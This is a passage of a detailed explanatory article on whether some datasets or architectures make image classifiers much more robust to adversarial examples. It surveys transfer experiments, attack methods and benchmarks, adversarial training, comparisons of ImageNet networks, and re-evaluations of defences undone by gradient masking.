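# Whether any training set or architecture is much more robust to adversarial examples than others

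## The claim and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a trained model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon", with high confidence according to OpenAI's account of the demonstration.

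Researchers soon found that networks with quite different designs share this weakness, and that a single altered picture often fools several of them. These findings might suggest the stronger claim that no training set or architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and operations, apart from its learned weights) makes a network much more robust than any other. If that were true, someone who needs a robust classifier would gain little by trying different datasets and architectures.

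### One altered image, several networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label, and looked for the change r of least Euclidean length that makes the network assign that label to x + r. Solving this exactly is too hard for most networks, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the network's loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label changed. The method worked on every image and network they tried, including AlexNet, a photograph classifier, which labelled altered versions of a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich".

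The idea that networks are all alike goes back to a further test in the same work. Szegedy and colleagues trained six small models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, built adversarial examples against each model, and tested them on the other five. Depending on the pair, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87.1% of them. The top figure comes from two linear classifiers that differ only in how strongly training penalised large weights, so it hardly counts as transfer between architectures. For two networks with 100 and 200 units in each hidden layer, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. These rates are modest, but larger random noise caused 0% errors in both networks, so the adversarial examples did transfer to some extent. One linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples built against the 100-unit network, but this is not evidence of transfer,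 because it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples built against a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other, while random noise of about the same size caused 2.2% to 2.6%. When they enlarged the changes by an average of about 40%, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while equally large noise still caused less than 3%. They called adversarial examples "somewhat universal" but added that their effectiveness "decreases considerably" against networks trained on a separate training set.

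This is good evidence that networks share weaknesses, but not that they are equally weak, because a transfer test does not measure how large a change is needed to fool each network. Szegedy and colleagues measured that separately and found that the average change per pixel needed to bring accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across the six models. The model that needed the largest change was a linear classifier that got 20% of clean test images wrong, so it is a poor example of a robust model. Among the models with less than 2% test error, the range was 0.058 to 0.086, a factor of about 1.5. The experiment also did not compare different datasets, since the two halves of MNIST are samples of the same one.

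Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why the same adversarial examples fool different models. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This change grows with n, so it can be large for an image, which has many inputs, even when ε is small. They argued that neural networks behave in a largely linear way because linear models are easy to train, and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool others.

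The same idea led to a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the cost's gradient with respect to the input. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the resulting images and a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4%. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not lower the error rate, which was 91.1% on examples built against the whole group. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

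Yet the paper also contains some of the first evidence against the claim. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, had an error rate of 55.4% under the same attack, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions of them well. Training a maxout network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images was more useful, reducing its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure needs some caution because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, but the gap is large for two networks of the same kind.

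Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, questioned whether the transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against overfitting. They suspected that researchers had treated it as such because they assumed that overfitting is random and would differ between two networks. Large networks can overfit in the same way, they argued, if they learn from the same dataset by the same optimisation procedure. They also rejected linearity as a sufficient cause of adversarial examples, citing earlier work by Tanay and Griffin, because a network's ordinary activations also grow with the number of inputs, so the attacker's contribution need not become large relative to them. If Galloway and colleagues are right, the networks of 2013 and 2014 failed together because researchers had trained them alike, and their shared failures tell us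 little about networks trained differently.

### Four readings of the claim

Nobody seems to have published the claim in exactly the words above. It summarises a common view, and the closest published statements are mostly about vulnerability in general. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote that "most existing machine learning classifiers are highly vulnerable to adversarial examples". Gleave, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, wrote that "All contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack." The title *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar generalisation about one family of architectures. The personal blog ceyxasm describes the weakness as applying to "every architecture,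 every dataset, every model that anyone had trained". None of these sources claims that all networks are *equally* vulnerable.

The closest scholarly wording comes from Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples arise from the uncertainty in a network's predictions, and that the functional form of this uncertainty is "independent of architecture, dataset, and training protocol". They reported the same form for MNIST, for two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and even for random data, and in linear models as well as deep and adversarially trained networks. But models can share this form and still differ greatly in robustness. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues evidently thought architecture made some difference, since their abstract also describes an automated search for robust architectures on CIFAR-10, which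 found designs more robust than previous attempts.

So the claim can mean at least four things, and different evidence decides each of them:

1. Under ordinary training, which uses unaltered examples only, no network resists attack.
2. When different architectures go through the same robust training, they end up about equally robust.
3. Datasets do not differ in the robustness they allow.
4. No network is immune.

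The statement "no network is immune" can be true while the other statements are all false, because it applies equally to a network that an attacker can fool on a third of its images and to one that fails on all of them. In theoretical work, a group at the University of Maryland identified a broad class of problems for which adversarial examples cannot be avoided, which supports the statement about immunity. The limits it derived depend on the data's distribution and number of dimensions, which is a reason to expect robustness to differ between datasets.

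A difference in robustness between two networks can come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure, and often comes from a mixture. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange in the online journal Distill, researchers who had shown that datasets play a role in adversarial examples listed "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset" among the things they did not claim. Training on adversarial examples counts as a change of procedure, even though the network sees altered images, because the original labelled images stay the same and the training algorithm makes the alterations itself, against the network as it learns.

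### Threat models and attacks

Any robustness figure assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the allowed changes formally. Given an input x that the classifier gets right, a distance measure, and a perturbation budget ε, the attacker may submit any valid input z within distance ε of x. If the classifier gives an incorrect class the highest score for z, then z is an adversarial example.

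Most work measures the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an l2 budget also allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. A budget is meaningful only if its norm is given, because the same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. For an image with n values, the l2 norm is at most √n times the l-infinity norm. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so, as Galloway and colleagues calculated, an l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows changes with an l2 norm of up to 8.4.

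Budgets differ between datasets as well. Croce and Hein tested most defended networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or an l2 budget of 0.5. The l-infinity budget was 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, nearly a third of the range from black to white. The MNIST budget can be this large because the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits after such changes.

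A white-box attacker can use the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker, who has no access to these, either queries the network and looks at its outputs or builds examples against a substitute network and hopes that they transfer. Robustness to white-box attacks is the stricter test because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point nearby, takes a step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, moves the result back inside the budget if the step leaves it, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method amounts to one such step.

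### Robust accuracy, minimum distortion and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. The minimum distortion of an input is the smallest change found that makes the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distortion is greater than ε (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). Plotted against ε, this share starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

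Both quantities depend on the attacker's skill. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. The reverse is true of certified accuracy, which counts only the inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the budget causes an error. For years, researchers chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is.

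AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for any new defence, removes that freedom. It is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically: they start with steps of 2ε, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the loss then shrinks to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A network's designer can cause this by multiplying all class scores by a large constant, which does not change any decision. The other version therefore uses a loss that divides the gap between two class scores by the spread among the highest scores, so that the constant cancels out. This version targets nine wrong classes in turn.

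The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label instead of working within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes, uses only the output scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB found no adversarial examples. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy to 39.99%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. Square Attack is a black-box attack, yet it did better than FAB and PGD, which have full access to the network. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. RobustBench, a public leaderboard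 of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its ranking. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack still gives no indication of how far its result is from the true worst case.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robust training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

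min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input and y its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. θ is the network's weights, δ is the change that the attacker adds, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance all those with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. L is the loss, which is large when the network gets x + δ wrong. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging change the attacker can make against the current weights, and the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of this loss low. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats with the next batch.

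If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model. PGD only finds local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much the losses at these maxima vary. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the conjecture, but not proof.

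It also covers only the changes in S, the set of allowed perturbations. Galloway and colleagues attacked the networks Mądry's group had released by adding one constant to every pixel, which mostly changes the shade of the background. They reported that on MNIST, with constants larger than the training budget of 0.3, the networks behaved worse than an undefended one.

### What counts as "much more robust"

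How much more robust one network appears than another depends on the measure and the attack budget. Suppose that two networks classify every unaltered image correctly, but an attacker can fool network A on any image by changing pixel values by 1/255 and needs 3/255 to fool network B. By minimum distortion, B is three times as hard to fool. At a budget of 2/255, A has a robust accuracy of 0% and B has 100%. At 4/255 both score 0%, so anyone who tested only at that budget would report that architecture and data make no difference.

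Real networks fail on different images at different distances, so their curves slope and sometimes cross. Scionis and colleagues found that nearly every defence changed its place in the AutoAttack ranking when they moved ε away from RobustBench's reference value. On CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under l-infinity, all ten models moved by at least two.

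Any of these robustness figures needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a useless classifier can score better than an accurate one. A classifier that labels every image a frog is impossible to fool, since no change to the input alters its answer. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10% at every budget, which is higher than that of any network AutoAttack reduces to zero.

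## Ordinarily trained image networks compared

Two large comparisons, from 2017 and 2018, ran the same attacks on many ordinarily trained networks. The attacks worked on every network, which supports the claim that no network resists attack after ordinary training. But some networks tolerated changes two or three times as large as others did.

### One power law for many networks

Cubuk and colleagues measured adversarial error, which they defined as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. If a network classifies 80% of clean images correctly and 65% of attacked ones, its adversarial error is 15 points. They found that for small attack budgets ε, this error grows roughly as Aε^B, where A sets the overall amount of error and B sets how quickly it rises with ε.

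The exponent B hardly changed from network to network. Under the fast gradient sign method, B lay between 0.9 and 1.1 for all the ImageNet networks tested. It lay between 0.9 and 1.2 for thousands of randomly chosen designs trained on MNIST, which included fully connected and convolutional networks (the latter apply the same small filters across the whole image). A 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave 0.99. A network trained on MNIST images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, gave 1.2 when attacked on those same images. Changing the attack had a larger effect. One step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability gave exponents between 1.8 and 2.5.

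Their explanation starts from the logits, the scores a network computes for each class before picking the highest. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits. A small change to the image moves the logits roughly in proportion to its size, so the attack closes the gap at some rate g, and the label flips when ε reaches Δ/g. The rate varies between images, but Cubuk and colleagues used its average over the dataset. The share of images whose label an attacker can flip with a change of size ε is then the share for which Δ is at most gε.

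To estimate how many images have such a small gap, Cubuk and colleagues treated the logits as independent draws from a single distribution. They showed that the probability density of the gap Δ then approaches a constant C as Δ goes to zero. The share of images with a gap below gε is therefore about Cgε, a power law with an exponent of 1.

The logits of a trained network are not independent, but the approximation worked well in tests. On MNIST, the linear estimate of the perturbation size needed to change each image's predicted class was close to the true value when that value was small. In more than 95% of successful fast gradient sign attacks with ε below 50 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the second-ranked class was the one that overtook the first. Cubuk and colleagues also drew five million sets of ten random numbers and compared the gaps between the largest numbers in each set with the logit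 gaps of NASNet-A, an ImageNet network. Near zero, the two distributions had essentially the same shape, which is what they meant by saying that the law also holds for random data.

The networks can still differ in robustness, because C and g can differ from one network to another. Suppose two networks both have an exponent of 1, and at some small budget one has an adversarial error of 5% and the other 20%. The first network then tolerates a change four times as large for the same error. In the measurements, adversarial error on ImageNet ranged from 10% to 25% at ε = 0.2. With an exponent near 1, the best network therefore tolerated a change about 2.5 times as large as the worst did. Two of these networks were adversarially trained, but NASNet-A, which was not, had a lower error than either.

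A budget of 0.2 is also only a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a twentieth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. As ε grows, the error levels off and the power law stops applying. The adversarially trained networks were much more robust than the others at these larger budgets, so the law poorly predicts the results of most robustness tests.

Cubuk and colleagues also changed the amount of error without changing the exponent. They added a penalty to the training loss that favoured more confident predictions, which left fewer MNIST images with small logit gaps. The network then resisted white-box attacks better, although the gap distributions kept the same exponents. It gained little against black-box attacks, so part of the improvement may have been gradient masking.

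The distance to an adversarial example can differ even more when both the dataset and the architecture change. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives results for the attack that Szegedy and colleagues introduced, measuring distortion as the l2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Average distortion was 0.089 for a small fully connected network on MNIST and 0.0107 for VGG16, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. The MNIST network tolerated a change about eight times as large, but these results don't show how much of the difference is due to the data and how much to the architecture.

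### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 networks trained on the same dataset, ImageNet. The networks came from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. They picked 1,000 validation images at random and, for each network, left out those it already misclassified.

They used four attacks. Two were the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, which is a form of projected gradient descent. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the squared l2 norm of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the attacker's chosen class has the highest logit. The fourth, EAD-L1, also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. For 100 of the images, they also computed a CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the change any attack would need.

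The main comparison used targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the network output a particular wrong label, here chosen at random. The one-step attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the iterated attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every network. Judged by success rate alone, all 18 networks therefore look equally weak.

Distortion gave a different picture. Su and colleagues searched for the attack settings that fooled each network with the smallest change, and plotted the distortion against accuracy. For the iterated attack they fitted this line, where ln is the natural logarithm and accuracy is a fraction:

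l-infinity distortion = [2.9 ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 0.01

AlexNet has an accuracy of 56.9%, so ln(1 − accuracy) is −0.84 and the line gives a distortion of about 0.038. For NASNet, with an accuracy of 82.7%, it gives about 0.011. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so these distortions are about 9.6 and 2.8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. By this measure, AlexNet is 3.4 times as hard to fool as NASNet. The line doesn't fit every point exactly, though. Su and colleagues remarked that 0.02 is roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion, which puts the measured value nearer 0.033.

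These figures are larger than the minimum distortion defined earlier, because an attacker who will accept any wrong label can usually succeed with a smaller change. The ratio of AlexNet's robustness to NASNet's also depends on the measure. It is only 1.9 on the line that Su and colleagues fitted to the CLEVER scores, but about 7 on their line for l2 distortion. The l2 ratio is less reliable because NASNet's value on that line is close to zero, so rounding in the published coefficients can change the ratio a lot.

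AlexNet's advantage is of limited use because it gets 43% of clean images wrong. VGG-16, with 71.5% accuracy, is a more practical comparison. Its distortion on the fitted l-infinity line is about 0.026, 2.3 times NASNet's.

Leaving out misclassified images could have favoured the weaker networks, because the images AlexNet gets right are probably easier than average. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly and found the same trend.

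Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size, since networks of the same family had similar robustness even when they differed in depth and number of parameters. The clearest contrast is between AlexNet, the most robust of the 18 networks, and MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the most vulnerable. Their accuracies are close, at 56.9% and 59.1%, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Training might explain some of it, because different teams had trained the networks over several years with different methods, and Su and colleagues did not retrain them in the same way.

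### Transfer between architectures

The early experiments on transfer had suggested that quite different networks share the same weaknesses. Su and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by running the adversarial examples built against each of the 18 networks on the other 17, for a total of 306 ordered pairs. The iterated attack transferred almost 100% of the time between ResNets of different depths, and also within the DenseNet and VGG families. Transfer to other families was often much weaker, except that examples built against VGG fooled networks of every other family well. Transfer to VGG was not always as strong. Examples built against VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those built against Inception-v2 fooled VGG much less often.

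These results are for a perturbation limit of 0.3, nearly a third of the full pixel range, and transfer rates were lower at 0.1 and 0.2. The attacks that make the smallest changes best show how close a network is to an error, but their examples were the least likely to fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred worst of all.

More recent tests have used smaller budgets and newer architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial examples against ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The plain iterated attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. It fooled the other convolutional networks between 17.7% (Inception-v3) and 36.5% (VGG-16) of the time. It fooled four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information from all of them, between 7.5% and 15.7%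 of the time.

A low transfer rate can also mean that the attack was poorly suited to transfer. One attack Wang and colleagues tested, GRA, succeeded 97.5% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, slightly less often than the plain iterated attack. But it fooled the other convolutional networks 81.9% to 84.6% of the time and the transformers 46.3% to 72.9%. The differences between targets shrank but did not disappear. *NAT* (2025) found a similar spread among 18 newer designs, many of which mix convolutions with transformer layers. In the first of three settings, its own attack succeeded on 92.1% of images against MobileViT but only 19.2% against CrossViT.

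Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, varied both the surrogate (the network the attacker builds the examples against) and the target. They altered 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, using an attack designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives the accuracy of eight ordinarily trained targets, first on the unaltered images and then on the images altered using each of four ordinarily trained surrogates. The last column is the average over the four surrogates.

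| Target | Clean | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 72.80% | 17.30% | 16.35% | 28.85% | 34.60% | 24.3% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.05% | 18.60% | 5.35% | 21.30% | 26.25% | 17.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 74.80% | 8.45% | 15.05% | 27.00% | 34.25% | 21.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.20% | 26.00% | 14.35% | 37.70% | 41.80% | 30.0% |
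| ResNetRS-152 | 80.60% | 30.65% | 23.75% | 43.80% | 43.55% | 35.4% |
| NASNet-Large | 80.60% | 27.15% | 24.20% | 40.85% | 47.85% | 35.0% |
| ViT-Base | 83.80% | 53.05% | 43.85% | 60.35% | 33.90% | 47.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.35% | 46.85% | 39.45% | 60.35% | 59.40% | 51.5% |

Similar designs still share weaknesses. DenseNet-201 did worst against examples from the smaller DenseNet, and ViT-Base did worst against those from the smaller transformer. But networks with the same family name are not always the most similar. MobileNetV3 did far worse against examples from EfficientNet-B0 than against those from MobileNetV2, which Awad and colleagues attribute to design elements it shares with EfficientNet.

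Results for ViT-Base also show why transfer is a poor measure of robustness. Its accuracy was 60.35% on examples built against MobileNetV2 and 33.90% on those built against ViT-Tiny, with the same attack and budget. Only the surrogate differed, so it must account for the gap.

Another kind of attack rarely transfers, even between similar networks. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from almost empty pictures and searches for ones that an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers) matches to a chosen target. Images built against one version of CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions, succeeded 93.9% of the time on that version, but only 1.1% of the time on another CLIP model that divides pictures into larger patches, and 0.6% on DINOv3, an encoder from a different family. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense,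 since they do not start from a correctly classified image, and hitting one chosen target is harder than causing any error. But they show that two networks can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same images.

### Are more accurate networks easier to fool?

Su and colleagues concluded that more accurate networks tend to be less robust, and warned that pursuing accuracy alone could make networks easier to attack. Their fitted line is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its downward slope is partly a result of how they chose the networks. They fitted it to only six of the 18: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six formed the Pareto frontier, meaning no other network beat any of them on both accuracy and distortion. Along any such frontier, higher accuracy has to come with lower distortion, because a network worse on both would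 not be on it.

Not all the networks off the frontier follow the trend. The least accurate of the 18, a MobileNet with 41.5% accuracy, was not on the frontier, so at least one more accurate network must have been at least as robust. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to l-infinity changes, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate.

Later white-box results only partly fit the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Su and colleagues described. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran AutoAttack on ImageNet networks at a range of perturbation budgets. Some of the more accurate ordinarily trained networks, including Swin-B at 83.4%, lost accuracy faster than others as the budget grew. The plain vision transformer ViT resisted large changes best, but its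 large version had a clean accuracy of only 75.2%. Pre-training on a larger set of 14 million images made Swin more accurate and less robust, but it raised both accuracy and robustness in ViT.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares four convolutional networks trained with the same procedure on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. This removes most of the differences in training that complicate the 2018 comparison. DenseNet-161 was both the most accurate network, at 83.30%, and the most robust, with 57.48% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.25. The budget is evidently measured in the l2 norm, since an ordinary photograph classifier would fail under an l-infinity budget that large. VGG-16 with batch normalisation was almost as accurate, at 82.52%, but fell to 41.36% under attack, the lowest of the four and 16 points below DenseNet-161.

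After adversarial training at that budget, the same four architectures scored between 73.60% and 78.32% under the attack. The lowest of these scores was 16 points above the highest after ordinary training, so for these four networks the training procedure mattered more than the architecture.

In the transfer attacks run by Awad and colleagues, the more accurate networks were also more robust. The two most accurate targets, EfficientNetV2-L and ViT-Base, kept average accuracies of 51.5% and 47.8% under attack, while the three least accurate kept between 17.9% and 24.3%. Similarity to the surrogate networks does not explain the gap, because the two most accurate targets also had close relatives among the surrogates. But a white-box attack could well rank these networks differently. NASNet was the easiest of 18 networks to fool directly in tests by Su and colleagues, but the large NASNet came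 fourth out of eight when Awad and colleagues attacked it through surrogates.

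## Defences whose measured advantage disappeared

Comparing networks by attacking them is fair only if the attack works about equally well on all of them. If an attack fails on one network for reasons unrelated to how small a change to the input can cause an error, that network will look more robust than it is. Two re-evaluations, in 2018 and 2020, covered 22 published methods, and 20 were weaker than their developers' tests had suggested.

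### Gradient masking

Suppose a classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs "high" if x is at least 0.45 and "low" otherwise. The correct output for x = 0.5 is "high". If the classifier's score changes smoothly with x, the loss rises as x falls, so a gradient-based attack lowers x and causes an error once x has fallen by more than 0.05.

Suppose the classifier first rounds x to the nearest tenth. Every input from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5, so the loss is constant over that range. Across all inputs, the gradient is zero except at the jumps between rounded values, where it is undefined. An attack that starts at 0.5 and follows the gradient therefore fails because it has no direction to move in. But the classifier still outputs "low" just below 0.45, exactly as before, so the minimum distortion is the same for both versions and only the attack's result has changed. Random guessing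 would quickly expose the problem, since with a budget of 0.08, about one guess in five falls below 0.45.

Image classifiers can contain the same staircase. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels in an image before classifying it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that gradients can also mislead an attack by being tiny, noisy or pointed the wrong way. It also shows that masking can inflate the CLEVER score, so the score is not a true lower bound on the change an attacker needs. Su and colleagues used this score alongside attacks to compare 18 ImageNet networks.

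A network is more robust only if its decision boundary lies further from the data, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this condition to distinguish robustness from gradient masking. Designers can introduce masking unintentionally, and it can then look like an advantage of the architecture. Binarised networks, which restrict their weights or activations to two values, sometimes did better under attack than ordinary networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) attributes this to stronger gradient masking and describes the robustness as only apparent.

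### The re-evaluation of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within each paper's stated threat model.

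They found three designs that cause the problem. Some defences contain steps that have no useful gradient, like the rounding above. Others make random choices each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is unreliable for the next. The third kind runs a long chain of computations before classifying, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows too large to use as it passes through them.

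The table compares some of the robust accuracies the developers reported with those from the re-test. The CIFAR-10 budget is an l-infinity norm of 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015.

| Defence | Dataset | Developers' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
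| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding is the clearest test of a change in architecture. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Its developers wanted to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But the encoding still rises in steps with the pixel value, and without adversarial training it gave no measurable improvement over a standard network. With adversarial training, the encoded network kept 30% accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept 47% without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attributed the difference to the weak attack that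 the developers had used in training, which left the encoded network vulnerable to a stronger one.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one before classifying it. By its developers' figures, it was about as robust as adversarial training, at 46% against 47%. In the re-test it fell 38 points behind, and adding it to an adversarially trained network made the network no more robust. Only the claims for Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it held up, so the remaining robustness came from the training procedure. The attack on Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, succeeded only partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy.

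### The re-evaluation of 2020

After 2018, developers tested their defences more carefully, and more of them used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most then did no better than a baseline model.

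Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues offered all the developers their code or adversarial examples. The developers of one defence did not reply to the first message, and the rest confirmed that the attacks worked. Many of the defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

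The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the failure of all thirteen does not show that every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another. But they did not drop any after seeing the results. They noted that some versions of these techniques might still improve robustness.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, changes only the architecture. In most image networks, each unit applies the same simple function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. K-winners-take-all instead keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the k largest, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient becomes useless. Xiao and colleagues designed the network to have this effect.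 This is the network on which Croce and Hein's black-box attack had beaten gradient-based attacks.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported an architecture that, without any adversarial training, had robust accuracy close to or above that of the best adversarially trained networks.

Their model, a deep convolutional network called ResNet152, receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. Each copy gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour. They took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye. They started from a standard version of ResNet152 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

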